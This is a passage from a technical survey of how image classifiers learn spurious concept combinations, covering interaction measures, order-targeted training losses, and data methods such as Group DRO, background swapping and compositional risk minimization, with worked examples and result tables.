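| *a*, *c* | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| *b*, *c* | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 5 | 5 − (2 + 1 + 1) + (1 + 1 + 0) − 0 = 3 |

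The values for single parts are their separate effects, and the only interaction is the three-way one, of 3. Snow adds nothing alone or with just a cab or just a blade, so a researcher who tested it with at most one other part would call it irrelevant. Hiding one part of the full image at a time and adding up the drops in score counts the three-way interaction three times, much as the atlas's linear estimate counted the interaction twice in the two-cue example. The score drops by 4 without the cab, by 4 without the blade and by 3 without the snow, for a total of 11 points.

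The formula comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi used it in 1963 to divide the gains of a coalition among its members. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, applied it to networks, with *v* as the network's log-odds for the correct class. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between two logits, so they are additive if the logits are. With more classes, they also depend on a non-linear total over all the wrong classes, so some interaction can appear even if every logit is additive.

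The interactions of all the sets inside *T* always add up to *v*(*T*). In the table, 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. This property, which papers on the method emphasize and call universal matching, holds for any list of scores, including random ones, so an exact match is not evidence that a network works by combining parts. Li and Zhang raise this concern themselves and look for other evidence.

### OR interactions and order

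In some combinations, any one of the parts is enough. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, illustrate the difference with a dog. The nose, tongue and cheek together form a snout, and hiding any of them removes its effect on the score. For the dog's speckled coat, one visible spotty region is enough. The *OR interaction* captures the second case:

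*I*_or(*S*) = −Σ over all *T* ⊆ *S* of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) × *v*(*N* ∖ *T*),

where *N* is the set of all parts and *N* ∖ *T* is what remains visible after hiding *T*. This is the AND formula with "visible" and "hidden" swapped, apart from the sign.

If an image has two spotty regions and scores 1 when either or both are visible, the OR interaction of the pair is −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1, and this one number describes the whole score. The AND formula needs three numbers for the same score: 1 for each region and −1 for the pair, to correct the double counting. The difference grows quickly with the number of regions. If any one of ten blue patches is enough to recognise the sky, there is one OR interaction but 1,023 AND interactions, each 1 or −1.

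Real scores mix AND and OR interactions, so researchers split each score *v*(*T*) into an AND share, 0.5*v*(*T*) + γ(*T*), and an OR share, 0.5*v*(*T*) − γ(*T*). They choose γ(*T*) to minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions, on the principle that the simplest explanation is the most likely to be right.

The *order* of an interaction is the number of parts in it. The snout has three parts, so its order is 3. In this literature, a single part's own effect counts as an interaction of order 1, even though it involves no other part.

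### How few interactions networks use

With ten parts, a network could have 1,023 different AND interactions on a single image. Li and Zhang counted the interactions larger than 5% of the largest one in networks trained on tables, 3D shapes and images, including handwritten digits and CelebA portraits with and without eyeglasses. Only about 20 to 80 per input passed this threshold.

Li and Zhang also tested whether the same interactions recur, since a random formula would not repeatedly produce the same combinations. For each class, the 30 to 100 most frequent interactions usually covered at least 60 to 80% of the strong interactions in individual inputs. Between two networks trained for the same task, 50 to 95% of the first network's strong interactions were also strong in the second, with the highest overlap for the largest interactions. The overlap was usually below 5% for randomly chosen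 sets. A given interaction also pushed the score in the same direction in more than 80% of inputs on average, compared with about half by chance. In a test on wireless signal data, this regularity declined as the researchers randomised more of the training labels, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee it.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set out to prove that interactions must be few, under three conditions:

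1. The network has no interactions above some order *M*.
2. On average, the score rises as more of the input becomes visible.
3. The score does not collapse when parts are hidden. If *m* visible parts give an average score of *u*, then a smaller number *m*′ must give at least (*m*′/*m*)^*p* × *u*, for some constant *p*.

The number of strong interactions of each order then grows roughly like *n*^*p*, where *n* is the number of parts, unless positive and negative interactions nearly cancel out. In three language models, *p* was around 0.9 to 1.5. For ten words of a sentence, these models had 29 to 51 strong interactions on average. The theoretical limit was 184 to 293, out of 1,024 possible sets.

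The first condition assumes part of the conclusion, since it rules out all complex interactions in advance. Ren and colleagues argue that an effect which disappears when any one of 100 parts is hidden would be an overfitted pattern that networks seldom learn. The second condition held for 85 to 90% of the sentences, and the rest also had few interactions, though somewhat more than these. The proof depends on the task but not on the type of network. If a network has to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, every digit matters and the interactions may not be sparse. The earlier table of buses and trucks shows a rule of this kind, but the rule has only two inputs, so it takes very few interactions to express.

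### Interactions that carry over to new images

A network may use few interactions and still use the wrong ones. To see when the wrong ones arise, researchers save copies of a network during training and measure the interactions in each copy. For example, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) trained the network VGG-16 for 256 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and computed AND and OR interactions on 200 validation images, one from each class.

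Ren and colleagues (2024) describe two phases of training. An untrained network mainly has medium-order interactions. In the first phase, the medium- and high-order interactions fade, leaving mostly low-order ones. In the second, the network gradually learns interactions of higher and higher order. The second phase starts around when test loss begins to exceed training loss, the usual sign of overfitting. They found this pattern in several networks for images, text and 3D shapes.

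Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, explain why the useless interactions cluster at medium orders. Ten parts can be grouped into 10 sets of one, 45 pairs, 252 sets of five and one set of ten. If every interaction is random noise of about the same size, the total strength at each order follows these counts, so it is low at both ends and high in the middle. The total strength of interactions that also hold on new data is instead highest at low orders and declines from there. Cheng and colleagues tested the idea by adding random noise to a trained network's weights and, in a second experiment, small adversarial changes to its input images. In both experiments, the total strength of the new interactions peaked at medium orders.

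Cheng and colleagues then fitted a mixture of the two profiles to real networks to estimate how much of each was present. As they added more noise, the estimated amount of useless interactions grew, while the amount of the other kind stayed about the same. The method estimates only these totals, and they acknowledge that it cannot determine whether a particular interaction will hold on new data.

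A few months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced a method for testing single interactions. They train a second network on the test set and compare the two networks on the same input. An interaction in the first network counts as generalisable if it is also strong in the second and pushes the score in the same direction. Their example is the pair "red features" and "long beak", which should support "flamingo" in both networks. They found that early training removes many interactions that fail this test and adds a few simple ones that pass. Interactions added later are more complex and pass less often, and the last ones mostly widen the gap between training and test loss.

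Whether these methods classify an interaction as generalisable depends on the test set. Suppose that the test images of buses and trucks come from the same city and rural district as the training images. A second network trained on the test images would learn that red vehicles in the city are buses, and He and colleagues' method would classify the interaction between "red" and "city" as generalisable. The interaction would fail the test only if the test set included red trucks in the city. The order of an interaction is no more reliable as a guide, because an accidental pair has order 2 if each concept fills one patch, and low-order interactions were the most likely to generalise in these studies.

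A classifier with few interactions is not necessarily safe, because an irrelevant part can dominate it while interacting little with other parts. Li and Zhang trained networks to distinguish birds from patches of background, then recoloured the images so that every bird was blue and every background red. Networks trained on the recoloured images reached 100% accuracy, and interactions between several patches made up a smaller share of their total effects. Colour alone was enough to classify these images, so there was little need to combine it with other cues. This agrees with LaBonte and Muthukumar's result that an easy cue hinders the learning of a pair.

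### Patches, masks and noise

One objection to this research is that the "parts" are often not concepts. In their image experiments, Cheng et al. and Ren et al. (2024) both chose ten patches at random from each picture. One patch might contain half a wheel and some road, and the same position in another photograph might show sky. Conversely, a lake may cover twenty patches, so a network that responds only to "water" could have many interactions between patches and none between concepts.

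Li and Zhang have two replies. First, they marked meaningful parts by hand in 50 portraits (such as the eyes, nose, mouth and hair) and 20 pictures of birds (such as the head, wing, tail and belly). Their results on recurring interactions depend on this marking, because it makes "left eye" the same part in every portrait. Second, they divided portraits automatically into *superpixels*, small regions of similar colour that tend to follow the outlines of objects. The interactions were still sparse, and some of the strongest were between regions that together formed half a face or a pair of eyes.

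The hand-marked parts cover only the object. Li and Zhang left the background out to save computation and averaged the interactions over different strengths of background, from fully masked to fully visible. This is sensible for studying the object, but it cannot detect an interaction between a bird and the water behind it. The superpixel pictures are only a few examples, and people easily find meaning in examples. The group is cautious on this point in some of its papers. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), for example, note in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that there is no accepted definition of a concept in a network. One way around the problem is to start from named concepts, as the classifiers with Choquet interaction weights in a later section do.

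A second objection is that the measured interactions depend on how the parts are hidden. Researchers have to replace a hidden part with something, usually the average colour of the dataset, and the result looks like a photograph with grey squares, which the network never saw in training. In the snowplow table, suppose that a different mask for the snow raised the score for cab and blade from 2 to 4 and changed nothing else. The interaction between cab and blade would then be 2 instead of 0, and the three-way interaction would be 1 instead of 3, even though the network was the same.

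The group's main reply is that objects are often partly hidden in real life, so a well-trained classifier should cope with missing parts. Ren and colleagues express this requirement in the second and third conditions of their 2023 proof, but they tested those conditions on language models with hidden words, which is weak evidence about image classifiers with parts of the image covered by grey squares. The group has also proposed choosing the replacement values that make the interactions sparsest. This gives a definite rule, but the resulting sparsity is no longer independent evidence about the network.

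Noise is a related difficulty. The AND formula for ten parts adds and subtracts 1,024 scores. If each score has an independent random error of 0.1, the result has a typical error of about 3.2, because the error grows with the square root of the number of terms. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also warns that small noise in a language model's output can significantly change the measured interactions, especially those of high order. It corrects for this by estimating a small noise term for each score and removing it. Some of the apparent instability of high-order interactions may therefore come from the measurement rather than the network.

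Interactions can be split between AND and OR in more than one way, and the most damaging result, from the group itself, is that the search for the simplest split can produce different answers. When Chen and colleagues ran the search twice on the same sentence and the same language model, with different starting values, the 100 strongest interactions from each run overlapped by only 21%. They therefore recommend extracting interactions from several networks at once and favouring those that the networks share.

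This should remove the quirks of single networks, such as Mu and Andreas's igloo effect, but not biases in the data that all the networks learned from, such as the colour of the water. The remaining interactions are candidates for checking because they could still reflect spurious composite features.

### The interaction bottleneck

To influence interactions during training, researchers need a quantity that they can estimate from a few masked images. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, worked with pairs of patches. For patches *i* and *j* and a set *S* of other visible patches, called the context, the interaction is

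Δ*v*(*i*, *j*, *S*) = *v*(*S* with *i* and *j*) − *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S* with *j*) + *v*(*S*).

They averaged this over all contexts of *m* patches and called the result the interaction of order *m*. Order here means the size of the context, not the number of interacting parts. In the snowplow table, cab and blade have an interaction of 0 at order 0, where nothing else is visible. At order 1, with snow in view, their interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3.

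Deng and colleagues measured the average size of these interactions at each order and found a U-shaped curve. Interactions were strong when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the patches were visible, and weak when about half were. The follow-up, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* by Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), reports the same curve in convolutional networks, vision transformers, language models and networks for 3D shapes and tables. The U shape appears early in training, for instance by the tenth pass through the data, and remains.

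Their explanation is that medium-sized contexts are too varied. Among *n* patches, a given pair has C(*n* − 2, *m*) possible contexts of size *m*, where C counts the ways to choose *m* items. Each context pushes the network's weights in its own direction during training. If these pushes average out to zero, the strength of the training signal at order *m* is proportional to

(*n* − *m* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × 1/√C(*n* − 2, *m*).

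With 12 patches, a pair of patches has one context of size 0, 252 of size 5 and one of size 10. The signal at order 5 is then about 1/29 as strong as at order 0 and less than half as strong as at order 10.

The predicted curve fits the measured one well, but only after the researchers replace *n* with a much smaller number, arguing that a network's internal features are highly redundant. The measure may also exaggerate the bottleneck. It averages over contexts before taking the absolute value, so an interaction that is strongly positive in some contexts and strongly negative in others nearly cancels out. A network could also depend heavily on a pair of patches in one half-visible scene, and this would barely affect the curve.

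### Losses that target an order

Deng and colleagues' two training losses rest on the difference between two scores. Draw a random set *S*₁ containing a fraction *r*₁ of the patches, and a larger set *S*₂ that includes *S*₁ and contains a fraction *r*₂. Then

Δ*u*(*r*₁, *r*₂) = average of [*v*(*S*₂) − (*r*₂/*r*₁) × *v*(*S*₁)].

The factor *r*₂/*r*₁ removes the separate effects of single patches. A patch with an effect of μ is visible in *S*₁ with probability *r*₁ and in *S*₂ with probability *r*₂. On average it contributes *r*₁μ to the first score and *r*₂μ to the second, so multiplying the first score by *r*₂/*r*₁ makes the two contributions cancel.

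An interaction *I* between *k* patches does not cancel. If the image has many patches, all *k* are visible with a probability of about *r*₁^*k* in *S*₁ and *r*₂^*k* in *S*₂. What remains is

*I* × *r*₂ × (*r*₂^(*k*−1) − *r*₁^(*k*−1)),

which is zero for *k* = 1 and has the sign of *I* for every larger *k*. The snowplow table is small enough to check exactly. With *r*₁ = 1/3 and *r*₂ = 1, Δ*u* is the full score minus three times the average score for a single part, or 5 − 3 × (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 3. This is the three-way interaction, with the separate effects gone.

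*r*₁ and *r*₂ determine which orders receive the most weight. The weight rises steadily with context size to a peak near *r*₁*n*, then falls to zero near *r*₂*n*. For ten patches with *r*₁ = 0.3 and *r*₂ = 0.7, the relative weights for contexts of 0 to 8 patches are 1.3, 2.7, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. In theory, contexts smaller than *r*₁*n* therefore still receive some weight, but in the experiments the losses mainly changed the orders between *r*₁*n* and *r*₂*n*.

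During training, the method computes Δ*u* for every class and treats the results as logits, which the standard formula turns into probabilities *P*. The encouraging loss is the usual classification loss on these probabilities:

*L*⁺ = −log *P*(correct class).

It is small when the chosen interactions are enough to identify the class. The penalising loss is

*L*⁻ = Σ over all classes *c* of *P*(*c*) × log *P*(*c*),

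which is lowest when all classes are equally likely, so that the chosen interactions reveal nothing about the label. The total is the ordinary loss plus λ₁*L*⁺ plus λ₂*L*⁻, where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each.

Suppose that Δ*u* is 3 for "snowplow" and 0 for "delivery truck", the only other class. The probabilities are then about 95% and 5%. If the image shows a snowplow, *L*⁺ is already low, at 0.05. *L*⁻ is −0.19 and would fall to its minimum of −0.69 if Δ*u* were equal for both classes, so training with *L*⁻ would shrink the interaction between cab, blade and snow.

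In both papers, the researchers trained three kinds of modified network. They used a penalty over the range from *r*₁ = 0.7 to *r*₂ = 1 for "low-order" networks, encouragement from 0.3 to 0.7 for "mid-order" networks, and a penalty from 0 to 0.5 for "high-order" networks. Measurements confirmed that the interactions shifted as intended. The high-order setting does not fit the formula as written, because *r*₂/*r*₁ is undefined when *r*₁ is 0. If the term with *S*₁ drops out, single patches no longer cancel, and the penalty also discourages the network from using them.

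### Accuracy, robustness and object structure

Accuracy changed little. The table shows results for VGG-16 on two standard image datasets. The accuracies come from the 2021 paper and the losses from the 2025 paper. The loss gap is the difference between test loss and training loss.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 training loss | CIFAR-10 loss gap | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet training loss | Tiny-ImageNet loss gap |
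|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.50% | 0.002 | 0.507 | 56.16% | 0.006 | 2.98 |
| Low-order | 89.99% | 0.059 | 0.396 | 55.60% | 0.226 | 1.75 |
| High-order | 90.84% | 0.002 | 0.614 | 55.36% | 0.011 | 3.35 |

The largest change in accuracy for any network and dataset in the 2021 paper was a gain of 2.7 points, for a low-order AlexNet on Tiny-ImageNet. Deng and colleagues concluded at the time that a network does not need interactions of any particular order to classify well.

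Deng and colleagues (2025) describe the low-order networks as generalising better because the gap between their training and test loss is smaller. The gap is smaller partly because these networks fit the training data less closely. But it shrinks by more than the training loss grows, so the test loss also falls, from about 2.99 to 1.98 on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy is nearly the same, so the low-order network probably makes about as many mistakes but is less confident in them. This is useful, but it is not the goal of removing a spurious feature.

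Robustness to deliberate attacks, measured as accuracy on inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors, changed much more. For an eight-layer network trained on census data, accuracy was 39.3% after normal training, 44.7% for the low-order version and 2.0% for the high-order one. On a second dataset, about television commercials, the figures were 25.9%, 28.9% and 20.6%. Mid-order networks also did worse than normal ones on both datasets.

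These attacks were all on tables with 10 or 12 columns, so they don't show that the losses protect image classifiers. Li and Zhang provide some indirect evidence on images. In a network that recognised handwritten threes, an attack changed interactions of order 6 by about 15 times their original size, and the effects of single parts by only 0.8 times theirs. Some of this difference is expected, because an interaction of order 6 combines 64 scores and accumulates the changes in all of them.

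Deng and colleagues masked images in two ways to test whether the networks used the structure of objects. One method hid patches at random, which breaks up the object, and the other hid only patches near the edge, leaving the centre intact. They used the difference in accuracy between the two to measure reliance on structure. High-order networks did much better with the centre intact. Low-order networks did about equally well either way, or better with random masking, which suggests they relied on local clues from all over the image. Normal networks fell in between.

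However, hiding the edges removes mostly background, whereas random masking removes both background and object. A network that relies on the lake behind a bird would therefore be hurt more by hiding the edges, and one that relies on the bird would be hurt more by random masking. High-order networks could have an advantage because they rely more on the object, because they are more sensitive to how its parts are arranged, or both. Testing them on images of a scrambled object against an intact background would help separate these explanations.

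The experiments in the two papers did not test the losses on a known spurious combination. They used ordinary image and tabular datasets, and did not define groups or measure worst-group accuracy. The losses are also poorly suited to removing spurious features in their current form. Because Δ*u* cancels the effects of single patches, the losses do not directly discourage a classifier from using an irrelevant part that contributes additively, as the background can in UrbanCars. The losses also treat all interactions of a given order alike, because they draw patches at random. A penalty strong enough to remove the accidental pair "red" and "city" would therefore also weaken the pair "wheel" and "window".

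A more selective loss could penalise Δ*v*(*i*, *j*, *S*) for only one chosen pair. Someone would have to choose the pair in advance and mark where the two concepts appear in each training image. The method would also have to handle overlapping concepts, since a vehicle's colour cannot be masked separately from the vehicle.

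## Training on new combinations of concepts

Changing the training images can be more selective than penalising interactions of a certain order, and it does not require locating the false combination inside the network. If the data already include a few exceptions to that combination, such as red trucks in the city, the simplest step is to give those images more weight.

### Giving rare groups more weight

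The standard baseline is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with the Waterbirds groups. Group DRO minimises the highest average loss of any group, instead of the average loss over all images. Suppose waterbirds on land have a loss of 0.9 and every other group has a loss of 0.1. The overall average is only 0.11, because waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set. Group DRO works to reduce the 0.9, so training concentrates on these 56 images until another group has the highest loss. Forming the groups requires a label for the irrelevant attribute, as well as the class, on every training image.

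Group DRO fails if the network memorises its training images, as it did with the waterbirds on land. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with either a much stronger penalty on large weights or early stopping. This raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

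### Removing one cue out of two

UrbanCars has two misleading cues, the background and a second object. Li and colleagues tested what happens when the attribute labels cover only one of them. They trained Group DRO with labels for both cues, for the background alone, or for the object alone, and did the same with a simpler method that discards images until all groups are the same size. The table gives accuracy on the training mixture and how many points it drops when a cue is misleading, with negative values for gains.

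| Method | Cues with labels | Accuracy, training mixture | Drop, background misleading | Drop, object misleading | Drop, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Equal group sizes | both | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
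| Equal group sizes | background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Equal group sizes | object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |

With labels for both cues, all three drops shrink, but accuracy is only 71.1%, probably because so few images are left to train on. Both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of the 4,000 training images per class, or ten images, and eight groups of ten give a training set of 80.

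With labels for the background alone, Group DRO reduces the background drop to 4.2 points but more than doubles the object drop. With labels for the object alone, it reduces the object drop but increases the background drop. Li and colleagues interpret the larger drop as greater reliance on the unlabeled cue, and call this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma because reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another.

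The drops could also grow even if the network weighs the other cue the same as before. In the earlier additive example, each cue adds 2 points to the correct label's lead or subtracts 2. If the car instead contributes only 1.5 and only the object misleads, the lead is 1.5 + 2 − 2 = 1.5, and the answer is right. Without the background's contribution, the lead falls to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The answer is then wrong, although the object counts for as much as before, because the matching background no longer compensates for the misleading object.

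The results for equal group sizes fit this account. With background labels, accuracy was 56.2% when only the object was misleading and 56.8% when both cues were, so the network had more or less stopped using the background. Under ordinary training, the two figures were 86.4% and 28.4%. A network that ignored the background but gave the object the same weight as before should have accuracies between those two figures, as this one did. A heavier weight on the object could produce the same numbers, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a partial repair leaves more errors on images where only the other cue is misleading.

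Li and colleagues also tried methods that need no attribute labels. Two of them, JTT and EIIL, train a network briefly and use its predictions to guess which images contain the shortcut. But the network learned the two cues at different times, and no single stopping point revealed both. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's predictions agreed with the background label on 82.6% of validation images and with the object label on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When EIIL used the network from the first pass, the drops were 4.2 points for the background and 24.7 for the object. When it used the network from the second, they were 21.5 and 6.8. JTT showed the same reversal.

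Some methods for discovering spurious cues rule out this situation by assumption. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) first train a network with a heavy penalty on its weights, so that it relies on the easiest cue as much as possible. They then cluster the images of each class to find groups that break the correlation. The method assumes that every image has at most one spurious attribute, but every UrbanCars image has two.

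The effect of removing a cue may depend on how strong the cue is. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on a nine-class version of ImageNet with informative backgrounds, added watermarks, or both, then tested them on images with shuffled cues. Networks trained with only backgrounds did worst, those with only watermarks did best, and those with both fell in between. Removing the watermarks from the training set that has both cues therefore makes the result worse, because only the background, the stronger cue, remains.

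Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, got the best results on UrbanCars. They made altered copies of the training images, some with backgrounds swapped between classes and some with objects swapped, and trained a separate final layer on each kind of copy. Another layer estimates which kind of alteration a new image most resembles, and the matching final layer gets more weight. The three drops in accuracy were 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, and accuracy on the training mixture was 96.7%. The method needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to know which cues to alter.

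The separate layers are useful because altering images to address one cue can make another more prominent. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Overlaying a similar watermark on all the test images cut the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons because the network associates the watermark with them. In a version with only the last layer retrained, the watermark raised carton accuracy by 30 points. Training on images with altered textures increased this gain to 36 points, probably because the watermark stood out more against the new textures.

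### Cutting photographs apart

Swapping backgrounds is easy in UrbanCars, where the researchers assembled the images from separate pieces. Ordinary photographs come without outlines. Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, obtain the pieces from the classifier itself:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. In each batch, select the images with the lowest loss, for example the lowest 60% on Waterbirds.
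3. Compute a heatmap of how much each pixel contributes to the prediction. Hide the 20% of pixels with the lowest scores, then 40%, and so on, and record the loss each time. Stop at the "elbow", just before the loss shoots up, and keep the pixels that are still visible.
4. Decide whether the visible part or the hidden part contains the object.
5. Take two images with different labels. Place the object from the first on the remainder of the second, and give the result the first image's label.
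6. Retrain only the last layer on the original and combined images.

For the third step, suppose that the loss is 0.05 with nothing hidden, 0.05 with 20% hidden, 0.06 with 40%, 0.10 with 60% and 1.90 with 80%. The elbow is at 60%, so the mask keeps the other 40% of the pixels. The fifth step then combines images *i* and *j* as

combined = *m*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + (1 − *m*ᵢ)(1 − *m*ⱼ)*x*ⱼ + (1 − *m*ᵢ)*m*ⱼ*b*,

where *x* is an image, *m* is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and *b* is the batch's average colour. The last term fills the hole that the second image's object leaves behind.

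Low-loss images mostly come from the large groups, such as waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Combining one of each produces a waterbird on land, which is one of the rare groups, without requiring background labels. High-loss images are less suitable because the network is more likely to have focused on the wrong part of them, and the combined image would then get the wrong label.

The fourth step, deciding whether the visible or the hidden part of the image is the object, is the weakest. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues decide once for the whole dataset. They try both options and keep the one with the higher worst-group accuracy on the validation set. On Waterbirds, treating the visible part as the object gave 88.4%, and treating the hidden part as the object gave 22.6%. The network had therefore focused mainly on the bird. Its worst-group accuracy after ordinary training was still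 only 70.8%, so a modest dependence on the background is enough to cause many errors.

The opposite choice was right for Dominoes, a set of images that each show a car or truck next to a handwritten digit. The digit matches the label 90% of the time and is easier to recognise than the vehicle. Keeping the visible part gave 19.6%, while inverting the mask gave 89.2%. The method needs no attribute labels on the training images, but without them on the validation images it would not be obvious which choice to make.

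On the test sets, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 92.3% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 89.2% on Dominoes. On MetaShift, where cats and dogs appear in settings absent from training, it rose from 61.3% to 78.3%. On CelebA, it rose from 41.7% to 81.9%, which is still below Group DRO's published figure of 88.9%.

CelebA doesn't suit the method because its irrelevant attribute is not confined to a separate region. Gender is visible in the face, but it is also correlated with the length and volume of the hair. According to the dataset's labels, 8% of people who are not blond are bald or wear a hat, compared with 0.6% of blond people. Pasting the hair onto another face carries these correlations over. The masks also missed some of the hair, and inverting them barely changed the validation result (83.9% against 84.6%).

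### Swapping backgrounds with no exceptions to learn from

A separate network can find the object more reliably than the classifier's own heatmap. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) marked the foreground on a coarse grid in a few hundred images (287 for Waterbirds). They trained a small detector on these images and used it to cut the object out of every training image. A generative model filled the hole in each background. While training the classifier, they resized, moved or rotated each object and pasted it onto a randomly chosen background.

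They tested this method, AutoBackSwap, on the usual Waterbirds training set and on a version from which they had removed every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. They also used two sets of computer-generated images. Spawrious has four dog breeds and six backgrounds, and Spurious Vehicles, which they built, has four types of vehicle in four settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

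| Method | Waterbirds, all groups | Waterbirds, no exceptions | Spawrious, many-to-many, hard | Spurious Vehicles, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 51.3% | 9.5% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 4.8% |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | 90.7% | 15.1% | 39.1% | 9.2% |
| Earlier method with exact object outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
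| AutoBackSwap | over 92.7% | 92.2% | 64.3% | 87.2% |

Reweighting cannot help in the second column, where the exceptions have been removed and all the landbirds are on land and all the waterbirds are on water. Group DRO can still balance the two remaining groups, but this only balances the classes, and the background still predicts the class as well as the bird does. The two methods that alter the images still work because they create the missing groups.

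In a *many-to-many* test, several classes share several backgrounds. For example, sedans and minivans might appear only in towns and on highways during training, and SUVs and pickup trucks only in rural and off-road settings. For testing, the two pairs of classes exchange settings. During training, the background narrows the options to two classes but doesn't identify which one is correct. A network can therefore classify every training image correctly by using the background to choose the pair and then telling the two classes in that pair apart. It never has to tell an SUV from a minivan. A network that relied fully on the background to choose the pair would get every test image wrong, because it would always choose the wrong pair.

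Ordinary training came fairly close to that on Spurious Vehicles, with 9.5% accuracy in the worst group and 37.9% on average. The worst-group figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points over three runs, but most of the other methods did no better. Only the two that separate the object from the background passed 85%. Using exact outlines instead of the detector raised AutoBackSwap from 87.2% to 90.1%, so the detector's mistakes in locating the vehicle account for part of the remaining error.

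These tests favour AutoBackSwap somewhat, because the background is the only spurious cue and the method always changes it. Its advantage over reweighting was also smaller on Spawrious. CLIP, which had not been trained for the task, did better than either method on the hard many-to-many test there, scoring 79.9%, but it scored only 31.5% on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the difference to the many dog pictures in such models' training data and to weaker links between dog breeds and backgrounds.

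The method tolerates some rough approximations. Filling the holes with the image's average colour instead of generated scenery reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only about 2 points. Labelling any grid square that touched the bird as foreground also did little harm. But labelling only the squares that the bird filled completely reduced accuracy sharply, presumably because parts of the bird remained in the "background" and continued to predict the label.

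Swapping backgrounds can also break an accidental combination that nobody has noticed. If every vehicle in the earlier example of buses and trucks gets a random background, half of the red vehicles in the city will be trucks, so "red and city" will no longer predict whether a vehicle is a bus or a truck, even though the colours haven't been altered. Swapping backgrounds would not break a combination of two attributes of the object itself, such as its colour and shape.

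### Calculating a missing combination

A model can also extend to missing combinations without any new images if it keeps the contribution of each attribute separate. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, develop a method of this kind, CRM for short. They assume that the probability of an image *x*, given its attributes *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ, has the form

*p*(*x* | *z*) = exp(−*E*₁(*x*, *z*₁) − … − *E*ₘ(*x*, *z*ₘ)) / *Z*(*z*).

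Each *E* is called an *energy*, and it is low when the image fits that value of the attribute, such as "waterbird" or "land background". *Z*(*z*) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each combination add up to one. An energy can be as complex as a neural network allows, but it can't depend on two attributes together. This restriction matters because some features do depend on two attributes jointly. For example, an otter's fur is wet in water but usually dry on a lawn, so its appearance depends on both the animal and the setting.

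The classifier predicts the whole combination rather than the label alone. With two attributes, its logit for a bird *y* on a background *a* is

−*E*₁(*x*, *y*) − *E*₂(*x*, *a*) + log *p*(*y*, *a*) − *B*(*y*, *a*),

where *p*(*y*, *a*) is the group's share of the training set and *B* is a correction that the classifier learns for each group. After training, CRM makes two changes. It replaces the training shares with equal shares for all groups, including the missing ones, and it replaces every *B* with a newly calculated value. To get the probability of "waterbird", it adds up the probabilities of waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

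Suppose that the training set has no waterbirds on land. Their energies still follow from the other three groups:

waterbird on land = landbird on land − landbird on water + waterbird on water.

The two landbird terms cancel, as do the two water terms, which leaves one term for "waterbird" and one for "land".

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small example, adapted here to birds. Let *u* measure how much the bird looks like a waterbird, with an average of 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Let *w* measure how much the background looks like water, with an average of 1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land backgrounds. Both are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, and the three training groups are equally common. The correction *B* is then the same for every group, so the probabilities depend only on the energies. The table shows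 a typical waterbird on land, with *u* = 1 and *w* = −1.

| Group | Logit | Value | Probability, three groups | Probability, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | *u* + *w* | 0 | 46.8% | 10.5% |
| Landbird on land | −*u* − *w* | 0 | 46.8% | 10.5% |
| Landbird on water | −*u* + *w* | −2 | 6.3% | 1.4% |
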